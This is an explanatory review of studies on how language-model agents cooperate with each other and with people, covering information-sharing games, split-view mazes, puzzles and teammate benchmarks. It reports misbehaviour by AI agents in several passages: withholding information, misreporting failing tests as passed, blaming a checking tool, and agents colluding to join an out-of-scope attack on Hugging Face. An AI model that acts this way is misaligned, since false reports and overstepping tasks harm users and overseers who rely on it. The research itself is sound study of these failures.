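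These experiments are only indirect evidence about how models work with people. Two copies of one model share their training and probably many of their blind spots. A person has information the model lacks, has her own reasons, and may get fed up and take over. Developers also train chat models mainly to assist people, so a model may treat a user differently from another model. But it is useful with any partner to explain what one knows, ask for what one lacks and help when one loses nothing by it. A model that fails to do these things with a copy of itself may well fail to do them with a person.

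### Help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten agents, all running on the same model, work for an imaginary company. Between them they hold 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four specific pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy.

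The agents are told to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate with one another. Each finished task adds $10,000 to the revenue of the agent that submits it. If Ann sends Bob a figure he needs, her own revenue stays the same, but the total goes up when Bob finishes his task. A selfish agent gains nothing by either helping or refusing, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that simply followed its instructions would send the figure, so compliance alone would be enough for a perfect result.

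The best strategy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send everything the others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, one for asking and one for submitting, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks in the game's twenty rounds. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17% of the optimum. The weaker o3-mini completed 103, or 50%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the optimum, at 79%.

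The results don't show that capability makes models less cooperative, although the paper's title suggests it does. Across the eight models, there was almost no correlation between how many tasks they finished and their place in a public ranking of chat models (r = 0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

To separate unwillingness from inability, Yadav and colleagues had software do half of the communicating. In one version, the software requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf, so the agents only had to decide whether to answer. In another, it answered every request truthfully, so an agent only had to ask for the right pieces and submit its work. The table shows finished tasks as a share of the optimum.

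| Model | Ordinary game | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

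o3 did almost perfectly when the software answered requests for it, so it can evidently ask for information and finish tasks. When o3 had to answer requests itself, the group accomplished almost nothing. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini fail mainly because they withhold information. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers requests well but is bad at asking for information.

The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to share is weaker than the evidence for o3. o3-mini scored 50% in the ordinary game and 17% when requests were automated, but if it were unwilling to share, it should have done about equally badly in both. With automated requests, it still answered 77% of them, down from 95%, but it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had every piece, also down from 95%. It may have struggled to handle so many requests alongside its own work, rather than refused to help.

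The agents also wrote private notes before acting, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for talk of withholding or bargaining. They found it in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5-mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 calls a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although no agent in the game needs to bargain.

In another note, o3 proposes to wait for replies before sending anything, "so I can retain what I need". It seems to have written this on the assumption that it would lose whatever it sent. Yadav and colleagues take the notes as signs of deliberate strategy rather than misunderstanding, but this one could show both. They also accept that a model's written reasoning may justify its choices instead of causing them. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated reason for answering requests first, to build goodwill, is rather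 strategic.

They then tried three remedies: spelling out the best strategy in the instructions, paying the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, and hiding the other agents' revenues, the public messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The payment nearly tripled o3's output, to 100 tasks, while the clearer instructions raised it to 63. For GPT-5-mini, the instructions worked better than the payment and doubled its output. That doesn't quite fit the diagnosis, because GPT-5-mini was supposed to know what to do already. Hiding information raised GPT-4.1-mini's output from 12 tasks to 25 but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

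With the payment, o3 still reached only about half of the optimum. The payment makes sharing worthwhile even for a purely selfish agent, so o3's improvement does not show that it had adopted the company's goal.

Recent models tend not to help when helping lowers their own payoff. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, they consistently defect, with or without reasoning switched on. The most effective ways to restore cooperation are binding contracts that pay players for certain outcomes and mediators who choose on the players' behalf. Repeating the game works much less well when the partners keep changing. Defecting in such games is at least in a player's own interest, so it is less puzzling than withholding something the player could share without losing anything.

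### Half a map each

In other experiments, the partners share one result and have no revenue of their own, so the main difficulty is building common ground. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes drawn in text symbols. Two agents each receive a copy of the maze with about half the squares hidden, and together the copies show the whole maze. The agents must agree on each move before making it, and they can talk however they like for up to 50 turns. Another model then extracts the route they agreed on, and a program checks it.

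The score measures how far along the shortest route the pair got. If the shortest route is eight steps long and their last valid position is two steps from the goal, they score (8 − 2)/8, or 0.75. Davidson and colleagues also tested each model alone, first with the whole maze and then with both half-hidden copies.

Half of the models solved the maze nearly every time when they could see all of it. About a third did significantly worse when given two copies of the maze, each half hidden. Nearly all did worse when working with a copy of themselves than they had alone. Davidson and colleagues call this drop the collaboration gap. It was especially large for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one.

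Two agents running on Grok 3, a model from xAI, went wrong because one gave positions as row and then column, and the other read them as column and then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so the agents had no early sign that they were talking about different squares. Much the same happens in Clark's example of the misheard "She's leaving", where nobody checks the listener's interpretation because it makes sense.

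The best openings prevented this. In its first message, o3 set out a coordinate system, said where the start was, asked for the squares it couldn't see, and proposed a next step. GPT-4.1-mini only explained what the symbols meant. In a larger sample of conversations, pairs that established these things more thoroughly also got further through the maze.

Who spoke first also affected the results. o3 and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 together when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In one conversation that GPT-4.1-mini began, o3 partly copied its partner's style and no longer tried to establish the whole map. Davidson and colleagues used this effect in a method they call relay inference, where a strong model starts the conversation and a weaker one then takes its place. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models. o3 had seen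 only half the maze at that point, so it could not have given them the answer. When o3 joined later instead, it helped less the longer the weaker models had already been talking.

o3, which opened these conversations so helpfully, was among the worst at sharing information in the company game. The two studies used different instructions and scoring, so comparing them can't show why. One possible reason is that agents in the company game could see a board of everyone's revenues, while agents in the maze had nothing to win separately. It seems unwise to call a model a good or bad cooperator based on one game.

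The person usually speaks first when working with an AI system, so if the effect of the opening carries over to people, the person's first message would affect how well the two work together. Davidson and colleagues suggest that people learn to work with AI, and that AI systems learn to work out what someone needs, as a librarian does when a reader asks a vague question. They did not test either suggestion with people.

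*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison from a maze to 32 kinds of puzzle and tested eleven models. The spatial puzzles were mostly routes through mazes and maps. The relational puzzles asked about networks such as family trees, and the constraint puzzles included seating plans and meeting schedules. Each model worked alone on the whole problem, then in a pair with each agent holding part of it. The "collaboration tax" is the score from working alone minus the score from working in a pair.

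The most informative part of the study is a control in which one agent receives both partial views and has to put them together itself. It faces the same two incomplete descriptions as the pair, but has nobody to talk to. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Puzzle | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
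| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

On spatial puzzles, the score falls by 0.322 between the first column and the last. Splitting the information into two views accounts for 0.049 of this drop, and splitting it between two agents accounts for the other 0.273, or 85%. The split between agents accounts for 86% of the drop on relational puzzles and 80% on constraint puzzles. An inability to combine information therefore doesn't explain most of the drop. The same models combine information well when they have all of it, but often don't when they have to get half of it from a partner.

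Sun and colleagues found that failed pairs tended to leave out one or more of four steps:

- They made claims that neither agent's information supported. A copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the walls of a street map with rows and columns swapped, and its partner never questioned them.
- They did not ask for what they lacked. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle without requesting any, and got one answer in twelve right.
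- They did not put the two views together before deciding. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on a single step through a maze and stopped there.
- They did not check the answer. Another copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map with a wall on one square, proposed a route across that square, and ended the conversation in the same message.

Two-thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two of these steps, so it is difficult to tell which omission caused the failures. A better test was to add four rules to the agents' instructions, requiring them to give a source for each claim, ask a specific question early on, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and let the partner rework the answer before they finished. Adding the rules closed about 38% of the gap, with a margin of error of 14 points. The agents wrote longer messages but took fewer turns, so they didn't improve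 just by talking for longer.

The weakest models lost about half of their solo score when they had to work in pairs, and stronger models lost less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro even did better in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles. In the company game, by contrast, willingness to share did not track capability.

Teams of agents can outperform a single agent in other settings too. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked teams to plan menus or share out jobs, giving each agent only part of the information, and compared them with a single agent that had all of it. The single agent usually did better. But on sharing out jobs, teams running on GPT-4.1-mini reached 50% of the best possible score, compared with 41% for the single agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that discussion gives agents a chance to detect their mistakes.

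Scores also depended on the form of the information. On menus with the guests' tastes written as numbers, a pair of agents running on GPT-5.1 scored 96%, and a single, fully informed agent scored 97%. When the agents instead received descriptions in ordinary language, which Ruth's guests are more likely to send, the pair scored 56% and the single agent 91%.

### Repeating what has already failed

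Agents may get a description right and still handle a setback badly. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (November 2026) tested pairs of agents on four puzzles adapted from psychology experiments with people. Each pair had 30 turns. Both agents could look at pictures of the puzzle in the first three, but only one could in the last.

1. One agent describes four abstract figures, and the other has to find them among similar ones and put them in the right order.
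2. Both see a grid and must turn it into a given pattern, but one can place only crosses and the other only noughts.
3. Each sees a different version of a scene, such as a kitchen with two objects missing, and together they have to find all the differences.
4. One sees a map and directs the other, who can move but cannot see it.

Pairs of agents succeeded in 60.5% of 400 conversations. They did best at comparing scenes (80%) and worst at describing figures (34%), a task like the one Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used to study how people agree on a description. Every conversation that ended within six turns succeeded, but a pair still working at turn 20 had a 19% chance of finishing.

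Hernandez and Wilson had a model list every problem in both successful and failed conversations, and grouped the 1,621 problems into six types. Two types concern perception (misreading a picture and misjudging space), two concern adaptation (losing track of progress and ignoring feedback), and two concern coordination (failing to verify the state of the task and communicating too vaguely). Failure to verify was the most common type, at 35% of all problems. In one conversation, the checking tool showed that one square was still wrong, but the agents declared the puzzle finished and attributed the error to the tool.

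Problems with verification were more common in the successful conversations than in the failed ones, perhaps because agents that did more had more opportunities to make mistakes. Ignoring feedback was a better sign of failure, occurring in 79% of failed conversations and 22% of successful ones. For example, an agent submitted a sequence of figures, learned that two were wrong, tried another sequence and then resubmitted the first.

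Responsiveness requires more than answering a partner. These agents replied to every message and still repeated an answer they knew to be wrong. Agents that take turns and agree politely might look cooperative in a transcript even when neither has changed its plan.

Hernandez and Wilson then added six rules to the agents' instructions, one for each type of problem. These included treating a first guess as tentative, never resubmitting a failed answer, and changing strategy after two failures. In 200 new conversations, the success rate rose to 70.5%. The rate rose on all four puzzles, but not by enough on any single puzzle to rule out chance.

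The study tested only GPT-4o, which is several generations old, so its failure rates should not be taken as those of current models. Hernandez and Wilson also list success rates of roughly 70 to 96% for people, but these come from experiments with different formats and participants, so they can't show how far behind people the agents were. Davidson and colleagues and Sun and colleagues tested one agent with all the information, but Hernandez and Wilson did not, so their results don't rule out that some pairs failed simply because GPT-4o could not see the figures clearly.

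### The newest models as teammates

Also in November 2026, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 much more recent models. Its Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark has 240 tasks based on real records and existing tests, including accident reports, clinical cases, negotiations and programming problems. A model first attempts each task alone with all the facts, and the task counts only if the model succeeds. It then does the task in a team where everyone behaves well, and finally in a team where one member causes a problem. That member follows a script, so every model faces much the same difficulty.

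With ordinary teammates, the leading models passed about 96% of the tasks they could do alone. Every model scored at least 20 points lower with the difficult teammate. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 77 out of 100, or 82 when it reasoned for longer, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was just behind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71, and the weakest model scored 19.

The companies' flagship models almost always reported misconduct and refused to take dangerous shortcuts. They also scored 88% on tasks where a teammate held the deciding fact without realising that it mattered, so the model had to keep asking. Models with openly available weights scored only 30%. The best models have therefore become good at asking for information, but these tasks don't test whether a model would give information away, as the company game did.

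The flagship models had the most trouble with conflict. In one task, two groups of campers share out food, water and firewood, and the best division is worth 39 points to the two groups combined. Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed that division. The other group's leader then threatened to walk away, and Claude accepted a division worth 37. With a pushy partner like this, the flagship models reached the best deal in 14% of runs, compared with 84% when the partner was reasonable. They asked about the partner's needs in 99% of runs and accepted the partner's offer in 81%.

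People could disagree about how bad this is. The models' deals were worth 95% of the maximum on average, and many people would give up two points to stop a colleague from leaving. Some of the tasks came from real negotiations between 13 pairs of people, and only one pair reached the best deal, though each person was bargaining for their own points. Still, a partner who asks about everyone's needs and then agrees to whatever the other side demands is closer to complying than to cooperating. In the company game, o3 did almost the opposite.

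Models' willingness to help each other can itself be a problem. Wu and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with one another. They joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they recognised that this was outside their task. If cooperation means advancing a shared goal, the agents may have cooperated very well. METR investigated and thought that a general inclination to help their "peers" was part of the reason they joined the attack.

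The flagship models took the initiative in 73% of the tests where the team needed something that was nobody's job. In one test, the model buys supplies for a university, and a supplier announces that prices will rise by 9% on Monday. A colleague on leave has a £18,640 order scheduled for that day. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early, which saved £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times but protected only its own orders from the increase. In a hospital task, Claude found that a patient with a latex allergy was in the wrong place on a colleague's surgery list, while Astra never opened the list.

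In a closer study of six models, 88 of 91 failures of this kind happened because the model never noticed the need. When the models did notice, they acted in 73 of 76 runs. They also noticed less when they were busy. Three of them took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet day, but in 72% on a day full of other work. Ruth's assistant may have missed Tom's holiday in the same way, by never looking for a clash, even if it would have mentioned one it found.

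Other failures came after the model had noticed the problem. In some tasks, the model took over from a weaker one that had cheated, for instance by adding a line of code only to pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised one such test as a mistake but kept the line and reported that everything passed. The flagship models handled 81% of these takeovers properly, although they passed 97% of the same tasks when they started from scratch. Across all the tests, 62% of the flagship models' failures came after they had named or questioned the problem.

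The other members of these teams were scripts or language models, so the scores show how models deal with certain situations, not how they deal with people. But an inability to do the tasks doesn't explain the poor teamwork, because the models could do them alone and nearly always managed them with reasonable partners.

### A missing ability or a missing habit

If a few extra instructions make a model a better partner, it seems the model already had the ability to cooperate but lacked the habit of asking, checking and passing things on. The control with both partial views supports this for combining information, and o3's opening message supports it for weaker models that can use a coordinate system once someone has proposed one.

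The prompts closed only part of the gap, though. The four rules that Sun and colleagues added closed less than half of it, and pairs in PARLEY still failed in almost three out of ten conversations. The remaining gap may come partly from habits that a prompt is too weak to change, and partly from limits in ability, such as misreading a picture or losing track of a long exchange. The experiments did not measure how much each contributes.

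The researchers also made some of the agents' decisions for them when they wrote the prompts. Sun and colleagues had a model describe 700 failures and grouped the descriptions by type, then wrote a rule telling agents to ask a question in their second message. An agent that follows the rule doesn't have to judge whether or when to ask. Much of being a good partner lies in that judgement, since asking takes time and is sometimes unnecessary. The results show that models can perform the right steps on request, but they show much less about whether models can tell when a step is worth taking. The failures to notice on busy days suggest that even the newest models are less reliable at that.

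In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model adds to a group by comparing the group's score with and without it. In 12 of 15 comparisons, the model's contribution was not significantly related to how well it did alone. This is partly to be expected, because a strong model adds little to a group that already contains others like it. Feng and colleagues also trained a model in a group with three others and rewarded it for the group's answer instead of its own. The group's results improved by 4 to 5 points on average, and the improvement carried over to ways of working together that the model hadn't practised. Rewarding the model for its own answers sometimes improved its performance alone but worsened the group's results.

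This training could have taught the model a new skill or only made it use one it already had, so the result doesn't settle the question. It does suggest that ordinary training leaves something out, because developers mostly reward models for what they produce alone. It is also some evidence against Grosz and Kraus's warning that designers can't add the ability to collaborate later, since Feng and colleagues started from a finished model.

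An assistant that can do something but doesn't do it unprompted can be as much of a nuisance to a user as one that can't do it at all. Ruth could tell her assistant to check every date against everything she has said about her guests, and it might then do so very well. But she would have to suspect the mistake already to write that instruction.

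## Experiments in which models work with people

A person working with a model reacts to what the model does, so if the two do badly together, it can be hard to tell which was responsible. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by using very simple games, setting tasks where they can calculate the best move, or replacing the person with a simulated user, which is a script or second model that plays the person's role.

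### Taking turns and crossing the road

Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing a tune for their duet again, but this time Ann prefers the jig and Bob the waltz. If both learn the jig, Ann gets 10 points and Bob gets 7. If both learn the waltz, Bob gets 10 and Ann gets 7. If they learn different tunes, neither gets anything. Game theorists call this Battle of the Sexes, and people who play it repeatedly often end up taking turns.

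In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds with a simple program that alternated between the two players' preferred options. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time, so their choices matched in only half of the rounds. But when the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it predicted correctly from the fifth round onwards. When they told it to make this prediction before each choice, it began to alternate too, and the share of matching rounds rose to 80%.

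The same prompt helped when GPT-4 played with people. Akata and colleagues had 195 participants play ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes and ten of a prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, without telling them whether the other player was human. When GPT-4 was prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it matched people's choices more often in Battle of the Sexes, and people scored more points. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two cooperated slightly more often, but people's scores were about the same. People were also more likely to think the prompted version was human.

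This looks like another case of a model not using an ability unless prompted. However, GPT-4 is several generations old, and the remedy may not work in other settings. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar instruction on five newer models in a game where a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing. Both can speed up or slow down. The first to cross gets a bonus, and both lose a lot of points if they collide. The researchers recorded 3,456 games between people, picked out 6,924 moments of decision, and had the models take over from one of the players at each.

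Telling the models to work out the other player's intention first did not significantly reduce their risk of a collision. Telling them to put safety first reduced it, but they gave way more often than people do. A third prompt worked better by describing what had distinguished the successful games between people: the outcome became clear early, one player went while the other yielded, and both considered who was better placed to go first.

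The recorded players could not react to the models, so this test can't show two partners adjusting to each other. Yang and colleagues therefore used the prompted models to train smaller programs that were fast enough to play with people in real time. The combined scores of a person and a program were nearly four times as high as with the baseline strategy, and 43% higher than those of two people playing each other. A system can learn to coordinate very well with people in one narrow situation, but here the researchers had to find out what makes coordination work and build it into the system.

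Newer models may still have trouble with Battle of the Sexes. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of the same model tried to coordinate without communicating. They did well in most two-player games, but copies of open-weight models (which anyone can download) scored below the game-theoretic baseline in Battle of the Sexes.

Models also differ so much that a result for one is weak evidence about another. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. The models coordinated about equally well, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive model generations, cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8% to 57% among Google's.

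*Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, November 2026) compared people and current models more directly, using the card game The Mind. Two players hold cards numbered between 1 and 100 and have to play them all in ascending order without communicating. The only clue to a partner's cards is how long the partner waits. In the study, 150 people and a range of models, including GPT-6 Astra, played with the same five scripted partners. One partner waits in proportion to the gap between its lowest card and the last card played. Another does the same but also adjusts its speed to the other player's.

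Yang and colleagues used scripted partners because when two people adapt to each other, it is hard to tell who is adapting to whom. The best models succeeded at least as often as people did. Like people, they seemed to treat a long silence as evidence that the partner had no low cards. But people adapted to their particular partner during the game, and none of the models did this efficiently. This suggests that a model can be good at working with partners in general while learning little about its current partner.

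### How people treat a machine

When their own interests conflict with the common interest, people tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people. Researchers call this the machine penalty.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, studied the machine penalty with 1,152 participants. Each participant exchanged messages with a partner before they played a prisoner's dilemma. The partner was either another person or a model that the researchers had instructed to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The cooperative model was meant to help its partner, and the fair one was meant to consider both players' results but give its own slightly more weight.

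People cooperated with the fair model about as much as with another person, even when they knew their partner was a machine. They cooperated significantly less with both the selfish model and the cooperative one. The cooperative model kept all its promises, and people rated it as more trustworthy but less intelligent than a human partner. They still broke their promises to it more often than to the fair model, even though the fair model sometimes broke its own.

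This is awkward for companies that train models mainly to be helpful, because people can easily exploit a partner that helps no matter what. But the partners played only once, so the model could not respond to bad treatment.

The penalty may disappear when partners can talk and will meet again. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2 and the rest with one another. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with a single conversation before the game and 85% with a conversation before every round.

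When they could chat before every round, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 about 8 percentage points more than with another person. The difference was barely statistically significant and faded in the later games, but there was no sign that people cooperated less with the model. No participants played one another without chat, so the experiment can't show whether people cooperate less with the model than with another person when they can't talk.

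GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first. After a defection, however, it retaliated for longer than people did. This may help explain why people treated it better than they treated the cooperative model in the 2024 experiment, though the two studies differ in many other ways. Participants kept nearly all their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out only about half their threats to punish it.

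### Deciding who should move

Players in these games each make their own moves, but partners on a shared task also have to decide who does what. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which they could calculate when a model should involve its partner.

The model and a person each control a figure in a small maze, and the team succeeds as soon as either figure reaches the exit. Only one figure can move per turn, and the model decides which. It can move its own figure or give the turn to the person, with or without recommending a direction. The person can ignore the recommendation. The model receives a description of the whole maze, while the person sees only the nearby squares.

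In a third of the games, both figures start five steps from the exit. In another third, the person's figure starts five steps away and the model's starts seven away, and in the remaining third these distances are swapped. When the person's figure is nearer, the team needs five turns if that figure does all the moving and seven if the model's does. The prompt does not mention these distances, but a model can work them out from the map.

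Li and colleagues first had each model solve 50 mazes alone. The last three columns show how often the model then gave the first turn to the person. Each figure is based on 40 games.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model nearer | Level | Person nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
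| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

Three of the models involved the person in about 80% of first decisions when that saved time, and almost never otherwise. Command R involved the person fairly often whether or not that helped, and was more likely to do so when it and the person started equally far away than when the person was nearer.

Four of the paper's authors played the human part in all 480 games. They knew what the study was about, which may have affected how well the teams did. Their knowledge can't have affected the first decisions, because the model makes those before the person has done anything. The prompt also doesn't tell the model that its "teammate" is a person. The first decisions therefore show whether a model recognises which figure is better placed, not how it responds to people.

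Command R may have been unable to tell which route was shorter, since it solved only 22% of the mazes on its own. It also dates from 2024, while the other three models are from 2026. Four models are too few to separate the effect of ability from other differences between old and new models.

None of the models gave away the first turn without recommending a direction. Li and colleagues point out that this kept the models involved in choosing the route. That was sensible in this maze, because the model had the whole map and the person didn't. The person could contribute a better position but no new knowledge. To find out whether a model will let someone else take charge, researchers would need a task in which the person sometimes knows better.

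### Agents with a simulated user

In most work, nobody can calculate the best next move, so researchers have to judge how an agent behaves during the task. *Collaborative Gym*, a framework by Yijia Shao and colleagues, was a forerunner of this approach. Li and colleagues note that it examined initiative and control as well as the finished work.

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents at the command line, where people type commands instead of clicking. Its 101 tasks include cleaning data, developing software and making slides. Each task has two versions. In one, the agent gets complete instructions and works alone. In the other, the user's opening message is incomplete, and the user supplies the rest as the work goes on. A program checks the result in the same way for both.

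The user is another model, GLM-5.3, which follows a script. On average, a script holds back about sixteen pieces of information. It also includes six situations that test how the agent treats the user. Liu and colleagues divide these into five dimensions of collaboration:

| Dimension | Example of a situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | The user thinks the task is simpler than it is | Revise the plan openly before acting |
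| Steerability | The user mentioned a constraint early on, and it matters much later | Still respect it |
| Observation and recovery | A command reports that it has saved something, but it hasn't | Check, and notice |
| Trust calibration | Some checks fail, and the user asks whether everything passed | Report the failures |
| Safety and risk awareness | The user wants a folder packaged, and it contains sensitive files | Leave those files out |

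Steerability resembles what Klein and his colleagues called directability, and understandability resembles their demand that people can see what a machine is doing.

An agent handles a situation correctly only if it meets every point on a checklist. It gets credit for a type of situation only if it handles that type correctly in at least 75% of the tasks where it comes up. Liu and colleagues average these results within each of the five dimensions and then across them to get a collaboration score. The joint score is the collaboration score multiplied by the share of tasks the agent completed with the user. Claude Opus 5, running in scaffolding software called Terminus-2, completed 62.4% of the tasks and had a collaboration score of 60.2%, so its joint score was 37.6%. This was the highest of all 33 combinations of model and scaffolding.

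These are the results, in percent, for six of the eleven models when they ran in Claude Code, another kind of scaffolding:

| Model | Tasks completed alone | Tasks completed with the user | Collaboration score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.4 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 30.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.2 | 58.4 | 46.9 | 27.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.6 | 51.5 | 41.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 52.5 | 51.5 | 36.0 | 18.5 |
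| Hy3 | 36.6 | 28.7 | 24.1 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.6 | 45.5 | 14.7 | 6.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol chose very well when to involve its partner in the maze, but it has the lowest joint score of the eleven models at the command line. Choosing who should move in the maze requires reading a map correctly at one moment, while command-line work requires an agent to keep track of what a user wants over a long task.

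Across the eleven models, the overall success rate was nearly the same with a simulated user (46.8%) as without one (47.4%). About 18% of runs went from failure to success when the user was added, and about as many went the other way. Some of these would probably have changed on any second attempt, since agents don't perform identically each time. The user mostly provides, bit by bit, information that the agent working alone had from the start, so the similar success rates don't show that users contribute nothing.

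Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are relatively good at making themselves understood and at observation and recovery, but weak in the other three dimensions. On observation and recovery, Claude Opus 5 scored between 78 and 100 out of 100, depending on the scaffolding, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 11 with all three scaffoldings. The weaknesses are more consistent, since no combination of model and scaffolding scored above 40 on steerability or above 50 on trust calibration.

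When the user changed the requirements several times, agents followed the latest request in 98.8% of cases, but they kept to an earlier constraint in only 54.4% and dealt properly with conflicting instructions in 29.3%. Sometimes an agent responded well to a constraint in conversation and then delivered work that broke it, a failure that anyone judging by the conversation alone would miss. For example, Ruth might tell such an assistant that she has £600, get a sensible reply, and still receive a plan that costs £710.

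The strict scoring makes some of the results look worse than they are. An agent scores zero on a type of situation unless it responds correctly at least 75% of the time, so a 74% success rate counts the same as never succeeding. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on safety in two of the three kinds of scaffolding. This means only that it fell short of 75% on every type of safety situation, but Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that the model actively ignores warnings and bypasses the user's authorisation.

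They also report that 91% of successful runs with a user included at least one failure of collaboration. Each task has six situations, so if failures were independent, an agent that handled each situation correctly two times out of three would fail at least once in about as many runs. Such an agent would be an unreliable but not hopeless partner.

The scaffolding also matters a great deal. With the same tasks and scripts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a collaboration score of 53.5% in Claude Code and 14.6% in Terminus-2. When a user finds an agent hard to work with, the cause may therefore be the scaffolding rather than the model.

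### What a simulated user can stand for

A script lets researchers put every agent in the same situation and decide in advance what a good response would be. They can have the user casually ask for something dangerous, or have the user mention a rule once and then check whether the agent remembers it an hour later. With real users, they might wait a long time for the right situation to arise, and no two agents would face quite the same one.

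The simulated user also has to follow its script. In RealCLI, the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found no harmful departure from the script in 98% of the runs it audited. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3, which played the user, were both among the models under test. This could have favoured some models, although a third of the checklist items rely at least partly on the state of the computer rather than on the conversation alone.

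The rules that make the simulated user fair to every agent also make it unlike a person. It isn't allowed to hint at what it hopes the agent will do, or to approve an idea that the script doesn't mention. Ruth would do both without thinking. The simulated user also has the complete task from the beginning and reveals it gradually. Real people often don't know what they want until they see a draft, and a good partner helps them find out. An agent can't give the simulated user this kind of help, because the script already specifies what the user wants.

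Mutual responsiveness is particularly hard to test with a simulated user, because the agent has to adjust to the user but the user adjusts very little in return. The simulated user decides when to speak based on what the agent has done, but its goal stays the same. It doesn't learn that the agent forgets constraints and start repeating them, as a person might, or get annoyed and finish the job itself.

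A simulated user also has no stake in the result. If the agent ruins a file, nobody loses work or trusts the agent less the next day. A test with a simulated user can show whether the agent gives a warning or keeps its word, which are signs of support and commitment, but not whether a real person would notice the warning or be right to rely on the agent afterwards.

Experiments with real people avoid some of these problems, but so far they have mostly used much simpler tasks, such as choosing between two options or controlling a car's speed. An agent that does well with a scripted user at the command line may not do equally well with a person. Bad results are easier to interpret, because an agent that forgets a constraint stated clearly by a patient and consistent scripted user will probably forget it with a real user too.

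### When asking less is good teamwork

In the maze, how often a model turned to its partner did not show how well it collaborated. Across the three starting positions, Command R gave the person the first turn in 42.5% of games, compared with 27.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Command R was not the better collaborator, though, because it involved the person whether or not that helped.

Li and colleagues argue that as models become more capable, they may rightly involve people less. If a model can do a step just as well alone, doing so saves its partner the trouble, and a model that keeps asking for help may be unable to do the job. To tell good judgement from poor ability, researchers need to know how well the model does alone and when the person has something to add.

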